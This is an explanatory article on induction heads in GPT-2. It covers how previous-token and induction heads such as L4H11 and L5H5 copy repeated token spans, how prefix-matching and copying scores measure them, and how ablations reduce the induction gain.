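# Induction heads and the copying of repeated token spans in GPT-2: how they work and how they can be weakened

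## What is GPT-2 doing when it copies a repeated span?

GPT-2 is a family of four language models that OpenAI released in 2019. A language model reads text and assigns a probability to each word or word-piece that could come next. When a passage occurs twice in the input, GPT-2 predicts the second copy far better than the first, even when the passage is gibberish that cannot have appeared in its training data. This improvement comes largely from induction heads, small components that find where the current word or word-piece occurred before and raise the probability of whatever followed it there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues named these heads in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) after finding them in models with only two layers, whereas the GPT-2 models have between 12 and 48 layers.

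### From tokens to a prediction

GPT-2 reads and predicts text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Radford, Wu and colleagues built the model and, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), describe its vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which they made by starting from single bytes and merging sequences that often occur together. Common words end up as one token, usually with the preceding space included. Rarer words are split into several. For example, the *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, a guide to the TransformerLens software library for experiments on the insides of models, shows "tokenized" split into "token" and "ized". GPT-2 can take in at most 1,024 tokens at a time. Any other information it uses has to come from its weights, the numbers that OpenAI set by training it to predict the next token in about 8 million web documents.

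All four sizes of GPT-2 share one design. The parameter and head counts below come from the *Model Selection Guide*, a web page for researchers choosing a model to study. Older papers often call the smallest model "117M", from a parameter count that OpenAI later corrected.

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Attention heads per layer | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 12 | 12 | 768 |
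| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | 24 | 16 | 1,024 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 36 | 20 | 1,280 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 48 | 25 | 1,600 |

GPT-2 first turns each token into a vector by adding two learned vectors, one for the token and one for its position in the input. The running vector at each position is the residual stream, and the width in the table is its length. Layers never overwrite it. Each one reads the stream, computes something and adds the result back, so that Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, can write the stream at position $i$ as an exact sum:

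$$x_i = \mathrm{emb}(t_i) + \mathrm{pos}(i) + \sum_{c} \Delta_c(i)$$

Here $t_i$ is the token at that position and $\Delta_c(i)$ is what component $c$ adds there. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can remove one term, let the rest of the model run, and measure what changes.

Each layer has a set of attention heads followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream at one position, passes it through a fixed curve that squashes most negative values to nearly zero, and adds a multiple of its output vector to the stream at the same position. Only attention heads can move information between positions, so any information from the first copy of a span that GPT-2 uses on the second must pass through attention at some point.

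Layer normalisation rescales the stream before an attention layer or an MLP reads it. GPT-2 subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift to each entry. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can fold everything except the division into the neighbouring weights. Because the division depends on the whole vector, a component that adds a very large vector to the stream usually makes the other components' contributions smaller after normalisation, and removing that vector makes them larger.

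After the last layer, GPT-2 normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to produce 50,257 logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns these into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The next-token loss, measured in nats, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0 if the model gave that token a probability of 1, 0.69 if it gave it one half, and 10.82 if it spread the probability evenly over the whole vocabulary.

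### Inside an attention head

GPT-2 small has 144 heads. Each works in a space of 64 dimensions, much narrower than the stream. At every position a head multiplies the normalised stream $x$ by three learned matrices to get a query $q = W_Q x$, a key $k = W_K x$ and a value $v = W_V x$. Queries and keys serve only for matching. The head scores position $j$, from the standpoint of position $i$, by the dot product of $i$'s query with $j$'s key, which is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. A softmax then turns the scores into weights:

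$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{64}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{64}\right)}$$

These weights are the attention pattern. The sum stops at $i$ because in GPT-2 no position can read from a later one. The exponentials make the weights lopsided: scaled scores of 4, 0 and 0 over three positions become weights of roughly 96, 2 and 2 per cent. The head averages the values with these weights, and a fourth matrix, $W_O$, brings the result back to the width of the stream:

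$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V x_j$$

Programmers usually implement an attention layer by stacking the results of all its heads and multiplying them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to running each head separately and adding up the outputs, so it makes sense to describe what a single head does.

They also showed that the four matrices affect the head's behavior only through two products. The query and key matrices enter the score as $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j$, so their product $W_Q^\top W_K$, called the QK circuit, alone determines where the head attends for a given stream. What the head writes once it attends somewhere depends on the product $W_O W_V$, called the OV circuit. In GPT-2 small, each product is a 768 by 768 matrix with rank at most 64.

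Copying needs both the QK circuit, which picks out the right earlier position, and the OV circuit, which raises the logit of the token at that position. An intervention can disrupt one circuit and leave the other intact. In an induction head, the matching also depends on an earlier head that stores information at each position about which token came before it.

A head's attention weights sum to 1, so it cannot attend to nothing. Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads with no earlier occurrence to match put their weight on the first token. Value vectors at such positions are small, so the head adds little. Researchers usually start a prompt with a BOS token (for "beginning of sequence") so that heads can put this weight there instead of on the first real word. OpenAI did not train GPT-2 to need a BOS token, but adding one still helps, and the model's end-of-text marker serves as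 the token. In a TransformerLens example, GPT-2 small has to finish a sentence with the right one of two names, and adding the BOS token raised the right name's lead over the wrong one from 2.8 to 6.8 logits.

### The repeated-block test

The standard test of copying uses random tokens instead of real text. In Wang's version, the prompt is a BOS token followed by 128 tokens drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary, then the same 128 tokens in the same order. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), an analysis of how GPT-2 small completes sentences with names, used blocks of 100 tokens, and the demonstration in TransformerLens uses 50. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) applies the same layout to new models with 1.7 billion parameters.

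Using random tokens removes nearly every other cue that could help the model predict the next token. In ordinary text, it can use the knowledge of grammar, topics, stock phrases and facts stored in its weights. Here, each token in the first block is independent of every token before it, so training can't make it predictable. Each token in the second block is the same as the one exactly 128 positions earlier. The first token of the second block is still unpredictable, because nothing before it indicates that a repeat is about to start. After that, the current token nearly always matches only one earlier position, since only about 15 per cent of blocks of 128 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 50,257 contain any token twice.

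Elhage and colleagues called this probably the hardest test for an induction head, because the usual statistics about which token follows which are useless. It also helps distinguish applying a rule from using a lookup table. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) stresses that the rule "A was followed by B, so after A expect B" works whatever A and B are, which a stored list of common sequences could not do.

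The measure that goes with the test is the induction gain, the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second. Let $T$ be the number of tokens in a block, $L_1$ and $L_2$ the average losses on the two blocks, and $x_{<t}$ everything in the prompt before token $x_t$. Then

$$G = L_1 - L_2, \qquad L_b = -\frac{1}{T} \sum_{x_t \,\in\, \text{block } b} \ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

A model that doesn't benefit from the repetition has a gain of about zero. Wang measured an average gain of 12.40 nats for GPT-2 small over 32 prompts. This means that, by geometric mean, the model gives the right token about 240,000 times as much probability in the second block as in the first.

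That figure exceeds 10.82 nats, the loss from guessing uniformly over the whole vocabulary. Since loss can't be negative, GPT-2 must do worse than a uniform guess on the first block. It does worse because its predictions favor tokens that are common in text, while the random draw picks every token equally often. In GPT-2 small, a fixed bias extracted with TransformerLens adds about 7 to the logit of a comma and subtracts nearly 4 from the logits of the most obscure tokens.

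Wang reports the effect of an intervention as the fraction of the gain it removes, $1 - G_{\text{after}}/G_{\text{before}}$. Because the gain is the difference between the losses on the two blocks, it shrinks when GPT-2 copies less and the second block becomes harder to predict. It would also shrink if the first block became easier to predict, which an intervention could cause just by making GPT-2 assign less probability to ordinary text. Looking at the two losses separately shows which block changed.

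The gain also doesn't show whether the model uses the order of the tokens. A model that gave equal probability to each of the 128 tokens in the first block, ignoring their order, would already reach a loss of about 4.85 nats in the second. To distinguish this from copying, researchers use the same prompts to check where individual heads attend.

### Repetition in ordinary text

Real documents often repeat names, quotations and lines of code. TransformerLens uses the example of a news article about Michael Jordan. Many surnames can follow "Michael", but once the article has used the full name, an induction head can attend from a new "Michael" to the earlier "Jordan" and make "Jordan" more likely as the next token. Olsson and colleagues give a longer example, in which induction heads make "sat on the mat" a more likely continuation of "The cat sat on the mat. The cat".

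In such text it is hard to tell how much of a good prediction comes from copying. GPT-2 may well predict "Jordan" after "Michael" without any earlier mention, just as the small models that Elhage and colleagues studied tend to store the fact that "Obama" often follows "Barack". A common word such as "the" may have already occurred twenty times with twenty different successors, so matching one token is not enough to find the right place to copy from. A repeated word can also be split into different tokens. "Claire" is one token in the middle of a sentence, but it becomes "Cl" and "aire" at the very start of a text, where no space comes before it.

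Copying also has less room to reduce the loss on ordinary English than on random tokens. GPT-2 small has a loss of 4.18 nats per token on a short passage of English documentation, according to TransformerLens. If the passage were repeated, perfect copying could save at most that much on the second reading, about a third of the gain on random blocks. The random test is best taken as a measure of how strong the copying mechanism is when nothing else helps predict the next token, not of how much GPT-2 relies on it in everyday text.

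Ordinary language can also repeat a meaning without repeating the tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) tested models other than GPT-2, replacing the outputs of 32 token-copying induction heads with their averages. Three of the models then began to paraphrase prose and code instead of reproducing it word for word. Repeated blocks of random tokens cannot reveal this kind of repetition, because a string of random tokens has no paraphrase.

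### Why researchers still use GPT-2

GPT-2 is useful to researchers because it is small and already well studied, though it is far behind current models and its text tends to wander off the subject after a few paragraphs. GPT-2 small runs on an ordinary computer without a graphics card, and its 144 heads are few enough to switch off one at a time. Wang charted every potential connection between the components of GPT-2 small in 15 seconds on one consumer graphics card, compared with 11 minutes for Pythia-6.9B.

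Researchers have also built tools for studying GPT-2 small. Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* page lists several sets of sparse autoencoders from OpenAI, Apollo Research and others. These autoencoders break a model's internal vectors into parts that are easier to interpret. Researchers can easily check a new claim about a head in GPT-2 small against earlier work on the same weights.

One drawback of studying GPT-2 is that OpenAI published no snapshots from its training, so nobody can watch the original model's induction heads form, although TransformerLens offers replicas from Stanford with about 600 snapshots each. GPT-2 also handles position in an older way. It adds a position vector to the residual stream at the start, whereas models such as Pythia include relative distance directly in the attention scores. Findings about how GPT-2 locates an earlier token may therefore not apply to newer models,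 even ones that copy just as well.

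## How does an induction head find and copy the next token?

An induction head depends on another head in an earlier layer. Suppose the input contains "A B … A". To predict B, the induction head at the second A has to attend to B's position, but nothing about the token B itself indicates that it followed an A. A previous-token head adds that information. Elhage and colleagues worked out the circuit in two-layer models without MLPs, where it runs as follows:

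1. At B's position, the previous-token head attends one position back, to A. It adds a vector to the residual stream at B's position that records "the token before this one was A".
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a key at every position. Its key matrix reads that record, so the key at B's position encodes A.
3. At the second A, the induction head computes a query from the current token. This query matches the key at B's position, which gets a high score and most of the attention.
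4. The OV circuit reads the token at B's position, which is B, and adds a vector to the stream at the second A that raises B's logit.

At each position, the induction head's key contains the previous token and its value contains the current token. A search for A therefore leads to the position right after the earlier A, which holds the token to copy.

### A five-token example

Consider a small example with a vocabulary of four tokens, BOS, A, B and C, and the prompt "BOS A B C A". Each token is represented by a one-hot vector, which has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere: BOS is (1,0,0,0), A is (0,1,0,0), B is (0,0,1,0) and C is (0,0,0,1). The residual stream has three slots of four numbers each, for the current token, the previous token and the prediction. GPT-2's residual stream isn't divided into separate slots like this, but its heads can also read and write along different directions.

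The previous-token head fills the second slot by copying the current-token slot from one position back. At position 1 the head can only attend to position 1, so it copies BOS. Let the induction head's query be 6 times the current-token slot, and its key be the token-before slot. The query at position 5 is then (0,6,0,0), and its dot products with the five keys are the scores below.

| Position | Current token | Token before (key) | Score from position 5 | Attention weight |
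|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BOS | (1,0,0,0) | 0 | 0.2% |
| 2 | A | (1,0,0,0) | 0 | 0.2% |
| 3 | B | (0,1,0,0) | 6 | 99.0% |
| 4 | C | (0,0,1,0) | 0 | 0.2% |
| 5 | A | (0,0,0,1) | 0 | 0.2% |

The weight on B is $e^6/(e^6+4)$, or 0.990. If the OV circuit writes 5 times the attended token into the prediction slot, B gets a logit of 4.95 and the other three tokens get logits near 0. Softmax turns these logits into a probability of 98 per cent for B.

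Without the previous-token head, every key is zero, all five scores are equal, and each position gets a weight of 20 per cent. The logits become 2 for A, which occurs twice, and 1 for each of the other tokens. B's probability falls to 17 per cent, and A becomes the most likely next token. The induction head still copies, but it copies from all five positions equally, regardless of the order of the tokens.

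At position 4, C has no earlier occurrence, so the induction head spreads its attention evenly over every position it can attend to. Adding a fixed score of 3 for BOS would make the head attend mostly to BOS instead, as real induction heads do in this case. BOS would then get 87 per cent of the attention at position 4, while B would still get 95 per cent at position 5.

### Why one attention layer is not enough

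Before the first attention layer, the residual stream at each position holds only a token vector and a position vector. The key at B's position can therefore depend on B and its position, but not on the token before B. If C replaces the first A in the example, a first-layer head at the last A still gives B the same score and reads the same value, even though B no longer follows an A. An architecture that mixed each key with the key one position back would avoid this problem, but GPT-2 doesn't do this.

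One-layer models can still copy in a cruder way. Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model mostly raised the probability of whatever token they attended to. These heads attend to earlier tokens that could plausibly follow the current one, based on the training data. This comes close to induction when a word is tokenized in two ways. For example, " Ralph" is one token with a space before it, but splits into "R" and "alph" without one. Some heads attend from a new "R" to an earlier " Ralph" and predict "alph". However, the link between "R" and " Ralph" is stored in the weights, so this method does not extend to random tokens.

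There is also a formal limit. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, define the task as returning the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current one. They prove that a one-layer transformer can do this for inputs of length $n$ only if

$$h \cdot m \cdot p \;\ge\; c\, n$$

where $h$ is the number of heads, $m$ the width of the stream, $p$ the number of bits of precision and $c$ a constant. Two layers are enough with a fixed number of heads, a fixed width and a precision that grows only with the logarithm of $n$.

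The proof uses the model to send a message. Alice holds $k$ bits, $f_1$ to $f_k$, and Bob holds an index $i^*$. Bob has to work out the bit $f_{i^*}$ from a single message by Alice. Alice doesn't know the index, so her message needs at least $k$ bits. Their inputs form the prompt $e_1 f_1 e_2 f_2 \dots e_k f_k\,?$, where $e_{i^*}$ is a question mark and every other $e$ is 0. The token after the earlier question mark is $f_{i^*}$, so a model that solves the induction task outputs the bit Bob needs.

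In a one-layer model, each head's output at the last position is a weighted average over the prompt. Alice can compute the part that comes from her bits, and Bob can compute the rest. For each head, she only has to send Bob her part of the average and its total weight. Across all heads, this takes a constant times $h \cdot m \cdot p$ bits, so $h \cdot m \cdot p$ must grow at least as fast as $k$. The argument fails for two layers because the first layer can make the key at $f_i$'s position depend on $e_i$, which Alice does not know.

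The theorem does not rule out a one-layer solution at GPT-2's scale. One layer of GPT-2 small has 12 heads and a width of 768, so at 32-bit precision the product of heads, width and precision is about 295,000, far more than the maximum input length of 1,024 tokens. But a one-layer solution would have to pack the whole prompt into the heads' outputs, and the MLP would then have to extract the right token from the mixture, which is much more complicated than matching a query to a shifted key.

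The basic circuit also doesn't do everything the formal task requires. If A had occurred twice earlier, followed by B the first time and C the second, the keys at B and C would match the query equally well and the head would divide its attention between them. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a guide to building transformers by hand for particular tasks, notes that the induction task has several variants, each with a slightly different construction.

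### Four terms in the attention score

To see how an earlier head can affect a later head's attention, split the stream at each position into two parts, $x_i = r_i + w_i$. Here $w_i$ is what the earlier head wrote and $r_i$ is everything else. Let $M = W_Q^\top W_K$ be the later head's QK circuit. The score that position $i$ gives to position $j$, before the division by $\sqrt{64}$, is then exactly

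$$x_i^\top M x_j = r_i^\top M r_j + \underbrace{r_i^\top M w_j}_{\text{K-composition}} + \underbrace{w_i^\top M r_j}_{\text{Q-composition}} + w_i^\top M w_j$$

The first term does not involve the earlier head. The earlier head's output enters through the key in the K-composition term, through the query in the Q-composition term, and through both in the last term. In the five-token example, the entire score of 6 comes from the K-composition term, because the query depends on the current token and the key depends on the previous-token head's output.

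Wang proved that, relative to the sizes of the matrices, the last term cannot be stronger than either one-sided term. In GPT-2 small, it never exceeded 0.35 times the weaker one-sided term in any of the 9,504 pairs of heads from different layers. A related term can still be useful when two different earlier heads contribute. If one records the previous token on the query side and the other records the token two back on the key side, the induction head can match a sequence of two tokens.

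An earlier head can also change what the later head copies without affecting where it attends. This is V-composition, in which the later head's values contain the earlier head's output. The two heads then act like one "virtual" head that moves information in two hops. Elhage and colleagues found that removing all such two-hop paths made little difference to a two-layer model's loss.

They measured how strongly two heads connect with the composition score. For K-composition it is

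$$C_K = \frac{\lVert M\, W_{OV} \rVert_F}{\lVert M \rVert_F\, \lVert W_{OV} \rVert_F}$$

where $W_{OV}$ is the earlier head's OV circuit and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For Q-composition, replace $M$ with its transpose, and for V-composition with the later head's OV circuit. The score runs from 0 to 1. It is high when the directions in which the earlier head writes most strongly are also those that the later head reads most strongly. For randomly oriented heads, the square of the score averages one divided by the width of the stream, which makes chance level about 0.036 in GPT-2 small.

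A high score shows that the directions overlap, but not that the later head matches A with A. To check this, Elhage and colleagues multiplied out the full token-to-token matrices and looked at their eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own score, as matching and copying both require. Random matrices have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. In the induction heads, the eigenvalues were overwhelmingly positive for both the K-composition term and the OV circuit. This is strong evidence but not proof, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the scores of some tokens.

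Even in these small models, the mechanism involved more than the two-head circuit. A software bug had distorted the paper's original diagram of composition scores. The corrected diagram still shows the link to the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. Redwood Research's *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* used causal scrubbing, which tests an explanation by replacing every internal value that the explanation treats as irrelevant with the value from another input. In a small model, a simple hypothesis like the two-head circuit explained 35 per cent of the loss that the researchers set out to explain. A somewhat more general hypothesis, which let information reach the induction heads by more paths, explained 89 per cent.

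Researchers usually identify induction heads in larger models by their behavior on repeated random tokens, which does not show how the heads find the right position. *Some common confusion about induction heads*, an essay by a former Redwood researcher, warns against assuming that every head with this behavior uses the two-head circuit. Showing that GPT-2's induction heads use this circuit therefore requires separate evidence.

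### L4H11 in GPT-2 small

In 69 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, the previous token gets more attention on average than the token at any other relative position. Using stricter criteria, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) label ten heads, in layers 2 to 6, as previous-token heads in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*. The clearest example is L4H11, which gives the previous token about a hundred times as much attention as all other positions combined. For L3H3, another strong example, the ratio is about two.

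L4H11 also has the strongest connection to the induction heads. Wang computed composition scores for every pair of heads in GPT-2 small from the weights alone. For each of the five induction heads that Wang had identified by their behavior, all in layers 5 to 7, L4H11 had the highest K-composition score of any earlier head. This ranking matters more than whether the scores are above chance, because 55 per cent of all head pairs in the model have K-composition scores at least two standard deviations above chance. Another 34 per cent are at least that far below it.

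Earlier work had more trouble finding such links in the weights. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found that plain composition scores in GPT-2 small were mostly noise, and that pairs of heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. They mainly illustrated this with a different circuit, one that stops the model from repeating the wrong name in a sentence, so the finding does not directly contradict Wang's ranking of the heads that write into induction heads.

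Merullo and colleagues then split each head's matrix into 64 parts, each of which writes along a single direction, and scored the parts separately. In their test case for K-composition, the link from L4H11 to the induction head L5H5, no part scored much higher than the rest. The method worked well for two other kinds of connection. In L8H6, for example, one part composed with the queries of the later head L9H9 far more than the other 63 did, scoring five standard deviations above the average.

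The link may still be strong despite that result. The signal from L8H6 to L9H9 mostly indicates which of two names to avoid, and a single number can carry that. A previous-token head has to pass on which of 50,257 tokens came before, and most of those tokens would be hard to tell apart with only one or two directions. L4H11 therefore plausibly uses many directions at once, and a method that looks for a single dominant direction would miss the connection.

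*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) breaks up the model's weights into interpretable components and applies them to a sentence in which "went" follows "John". At the position of "went", L4H11 contributes most to two components. One represents that the previous token is a name like "John", "James" or "Joan", and the other represents that it is a name of any kind. The induction head L5H5 reads this kind of information to form its attention pattern. The record of the previous token thus seems to include its general category as well as its identity, which would help explain why the record needs more than one or two directions.

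### Does GPT-2 use the connection?

A composition score shows only that one head could influence another. Wang describes the map as a chart of "potential connectivity, not traffic". The score is the same for every input, but L4H11's output depends on the text. The effect of that output on a later head also depends on that head's query, the outputs of other components, and layer normalisation. Showing that a connection matters on a given prompt therefore requires running the model.

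One option is to break down the attention score on that prompt with QK attributions, a method described in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of research articles from Anthropic. The method uses sparse autoencoders to express the residual stream at each position as a sum of interpretable features. The score is a dot product of two linear functions of the stream, so it becomes a sum over pairs of features, one from the query's position and one from the key's. In the two-head circuit, the largest terms should pair the query feature "this token is A" with the key feature "the previous token was A".

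A more direct test is to change what L4H11 attends to. When GPT-2 small is prompted to repeat a string in which "turtle" follows "ninja", it gives "turtle" a probability of 99 per cent after the second "ninja". Editing L4H11's attention pattern so that the head copies information about "ninja" to the position of "pirate" instead of "turtle", and doubling the head's output, lowers the probability of "turtle" to 26 per cent and raises that of "pirate" to 65 per cent. This is the change we would expect from the two-head circuit, because the key that matches "ninja" is now at the position of "pirate".

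Without the doubling, the same edit changes the probabilities very little, which suggests that L4H11 is not the only source of the record. Similarly, in Wang's ablation, replacing L4H11's output with its average removed only 1.9 per cent of the induction gain, or about 0.24 of 12.40 nats. Removing a random head from the same layer typically removed 0.1 per cent. The other previous-token heads presumably write similar records, so the induction heads lose little when L4H11 is missing, even though it has the strongest connection in the weights.

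MLP neurons also contribute, but in a more scattered way. Wang ranked neurons by how strongly they connect to the five induction heads and found the strongest ones concentrated in layer 4, the same layer as L4H11. Ablating the top 100 removed less than 1 per cent of the induction gain. Ablating the top 1,000 (2.7 per cent of the model's neurons) removed 19.5 per cent, while random sets of the same size removed about 0.1 per cent. Still, most of the induction heads' input comes from other heads. Each layer has twelve heads, and four of the five induction heads are among the three in their layer with the weakest connections from neurons.

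### How L4H11 finds the previous token

Using the position vectors that GPT-2 adds at the start would be an imprecise way for a head to attend one position back. The head could form a query from the current position's vector that matches the previous position's key, but GPT-2 small's 1,024 position vectors lie along a helix, and neighbouring vectors are very similar.

L4H11 does not rely on each position having its own vector. Averaging the position vectors in groups of ten, so that ten neighbouring positions share the same vector, hardly changes L4H11's attention pattern, and GPT-2 still copies the right word with over 99 per cent confidence. This fits Wang's map of the weights, in which the heads of layers 1 and 2 read the original position vectors more than expected by chance and nearly all the other heads read them less.

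The model instead appears to find the previous token in stages. Some heads in the first layers attend roughly evenly to all earlier tokens and write a new positional signal into the stream. Then several heads, including L2H2 and L3H3, use this signal to attend roughly to the previous token. They give later tokens higher scores. Since GPT-2 blocks attention to future tokens, the current token would otherwise score highest. But these heads also lower the score of any token that matches the current one, which leaves the previous token with the highest score.

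In a made-up example, the position two back scores 1, the previous position 2 and the current position 3, and any position whose token matches the current one has 4 subtracted from its score. The current token matches itself, so the scores become 1, 2 and −1, and the head attends to the previous position, which has the highest score. If the previous token is also the same as the current one, the scores become 1, −2 and −1, and the head attends two positions back.

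L4H11 combines the outputs of these rougher heads into a much sharper pattern. Its scores have a clear peak at the previous position, rather than just a dip at the current one. Blurring the positional signal in the stream just before L2H2 ruins that head's attention pattern, but doing the same just before L4H11 has little effect, because the earlier heads have already used that signal. Stopping the heads in layers 0 to 3 from attending to the previous token at every fifth position breaks L4H11's pattern at those positions.

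L4H11 depends on the rougher heads, so it also has trouble with identical neighbouring tokens. In the span "A A B", the second A may not get a proper record that an A came before it, while B does. When the span repeats, an induction head at the first A would then tend to attend to B and skip the second A. Tests with random tokens rarely reveal this problem, since only about one in 400 blocks of 128 random tokens contains the same token twice in a row. Doubled tokens are more common in ordinary text, for example in "ha ha" or rows of punctuation.

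### The route through positions

A model that stores position vectors in its residual stream, as GPT-2 does, could also find the token to copy by its position. In the prompt "BOS A B C A", a head at position 5 could attend to the earlier A at position 2 and copy that position's vector into the stream at position 5. A head in a later layer could then use this vector in its query to match the key at position 3, which holds B. This is Q-composition, because the first head's output enters the later head through its query. It still needs two layers, but it doesn't require each position to store which token came before it.

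The shift by one position is possible if the position vectors have a regular shape. Elhage and colleagues point out that when the vectors are made of sine waves, moving one place along is the same as rotating the vector, so one fixed matrix can do it at every position. GPT-2 learned its position vectors, but they form a helix regular enough that a single matrix could plausibly do much the same. Researchers often call this pointer arithmetic, because the head computes with a token's address instead of the token itself.

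GPT-2 small has some of the parts needed for pointer arithmetic. Yamagiwa and colleagues label three duplicate-token heads, L0H1, L0H5 and L3H0, which attend to earlier occurrences of the current token. It is less clear what information these heads pass on. Merullo and colleagues traced a two-dimensional signal from L3H0 to later heads and found that, on random tokens, it separates tokens that have occurred before from those that have not. Pointer arithmetic would also need the position of the earlier occurrence.

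The "ninja" experiment is better evidence for the route through previous tokens. Changing L4H11's attention moved the record of "ninja" to another token but left the earlier "ninja" in place. A head that found the earlier "ninja" and shifted by one would still have arrived at "turtle". The remaining 26 per cent for "turtle" could equally come from pointer arithmetic or from the other previous-token heads.

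The results on position vectors are harder to interpret. GPT-2 keeps copying when ten neighbouring positions share one vector. A head could not use those shared vectors to pick out the next position, but it might still use the finer signal that early heads write. Deleting certain positional directions from the residual stream stops most copying, but this would happen on either route, because previous-token heads also rely on position information. To tell the routes apart, one could change only the position information that a duplicate-token head copies to the second A, and check whether the induction heads' attention moves with it.

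## Which heads and layers of GPT-2 do the copying?

In GPT-2 small, the heads that attend most strongly to the token to be copied are L5H1, L5H5, L6H9, L7H2 and L7H10. Wang identified these five heads, which are near the middle of the model, by their behavior on repeated random blocks. In GPT-2 medium and large, the top heads are also about halfway up on average, but the top five account for much less of the copying than in GPT-2 small.

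### The prefix-matching score

Suppose that BOS is at position 0, a block of $T$ random tokens fills positions 1 to $T$, and the same block fills positions $T+1$ to $2T$. The token at position $i$ in the second block also occurred at position $i-T$. The token after that earlier occurrence is at position $i-T+1$, which is where an induction head should attend. A head's prefix-matching score is its average attention to that position:

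$$S = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=T+1}^{2T} A_{i,\; i-T+1}$$

In the prompt "BOS A B C A B C", for example, $T$ is 3 and the second A is at position 4, so the score counts its attention to position 2, which holds B. A head would score 1 if it always put all its attention on the right token, and about $\ln 2 / T$, or 0.005 for blocks of 128 tokens, if it spread its attention evenly over the current token and all earlier ones. Researchers usually average the score over several prompts.

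If we draw the attention pattern as a grid, with a row for each position and a column for each position it can attend to, the entries summed in the score lie on a line parallel to the main diagonal and $T-1$ columns to its left. An induction head has a bright stripe along this line, starting where the second block begins. In the rows for the first block, the first column is bright instead, because the head attends mostly to BOS.

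It is easy to measure the wrong stripe through an off-by-one error. One column further left, at $i-T$, is the earlier A itself instead of the B that followed it, and duplicate-token heads attend there. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) reports that on repeated random tokens in GPT-2 small, L0H5 gives 72 per cent of its attention to the earlier occurrence of the current token, whereas L5H5 gives 93 per cent to the token after it. With this error, L0H5 would look like a strong induction head and L5H5 would score at most 0.07. A high score for a head in layer 0 is a good sign of the mistake, since the keys in that layer contain no information about the previous token.

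The most widely used definition contains a similar slip. Olsson and colleagues define prefix matching as attending to earlier tokens "that were followed by" the current token, which literally means the token before the earlier A. They clearly mean B, the token after that A, because they also describe the target as the token that induction would suggest comes next. Their original wording, "preceded by", was right, but they changed it in a correction in September 2022.

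### The copying score

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as one that attends to B and raises B's logit. They used these two behaviors, instead of the circuit behind them, because analysing the weights is much harder in large models with MLPs.

The copying score is calculated by running the model on 25 random tokens and taking what the head adds to the residual stream. Multiplying this by the unembedding matrix gives the head's direct effect on every logit, ignoring later layers. Subtracting the average effect and setting negative values to zero leaves only the increases relative to that average. The score compares the increase for the attended token with the increases for all the tokens in the sample. It ranges from −1, if the head raises only the logits of other tokens, to 1, if it raises only the logit of the attended token.

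The prefix-matching score depends on a head's QK circuit and the copying score on its OV circuit, so a head can do well on one and badly on the other. The copying heads in one-layer models would fail the prefix-matching test. Conversely, a head could attend to B, producing a perfect stripe, but make copying worse by lowering B's logit. Heads that perform copy suppression lower the logits of attended tokens that the model already predicts.

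In the models that Olsson and colleagues trained, heads with a positive prefix-matching score were more likely to have a positive copying score, especially when the prefix-matching score was very high. Both scores also agreed well with weight-based measures in small attention-only models, where such measures are easier to calculate. These results partly justify the common shortcut of measuring only attention, which Wang and Adler and colleagues both took for GPT-2. But their lists contain prefix-matching heads, some of which might not copy.

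A low copying score is also weaker evidence than it looks. It measures only a head's direct effect on the logits, but six later layers of GPT-2 small can use L5H5's output. Olsson and colleagues also forgot to put a start token before the random tokens in their copying test. They note that without one, some heads that match prefixes on real data get unusually low scores on test sequences.

### The top heads in each size of GPT-2

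Wang ranked the heads of three GPT-2 models by prefix-matching score and took the top five in each. In the table, depth is the layer number divided by the last layer's number, so the first layer is at 0 per cent and the last at 100 per cent.

| Model | Top five heads | Depth of each | Average depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | L5H1, L5H5, L6H9, L7H2, L7H10 | 45, 45, 55, 64, 64% | 55% |
| GPT-2 medium | L7H2, L9H9, L11H1, L12H1, L18H5 | 30, 39, 48, 52, 78% | 50% |
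| GPT-2 large | L16H0, L16H9, L17H4, L19H4, L22H17 | 46, 46, 49, 54, 63% | 51% |

The average hardly changes even though GPT-2 large has three times as many layers as GPT-2 small. The spread does change, with the top heads of GPT-2 medium running from layer 7 to layer 18, nearly half the model. Head numbers don't correspond across models, so it is a coincidence that L7H2 appears in two of the lists.

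There is less evidence for GPT-2 XL. Tom Lieberum looked for induction heads in public models and described his results in a comment that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper. He gave GPT-2 XL a long passage from *Harry Potter* in which the first paragraph occurs twice. In L21H20, nearly every token of the second copy attended to the token after its counterpart in the first. This head is at 45 per cent depth, similar to the induction heads in the smaller models, but one example does not show that it is the strongest induction head in GPT-2 XL.

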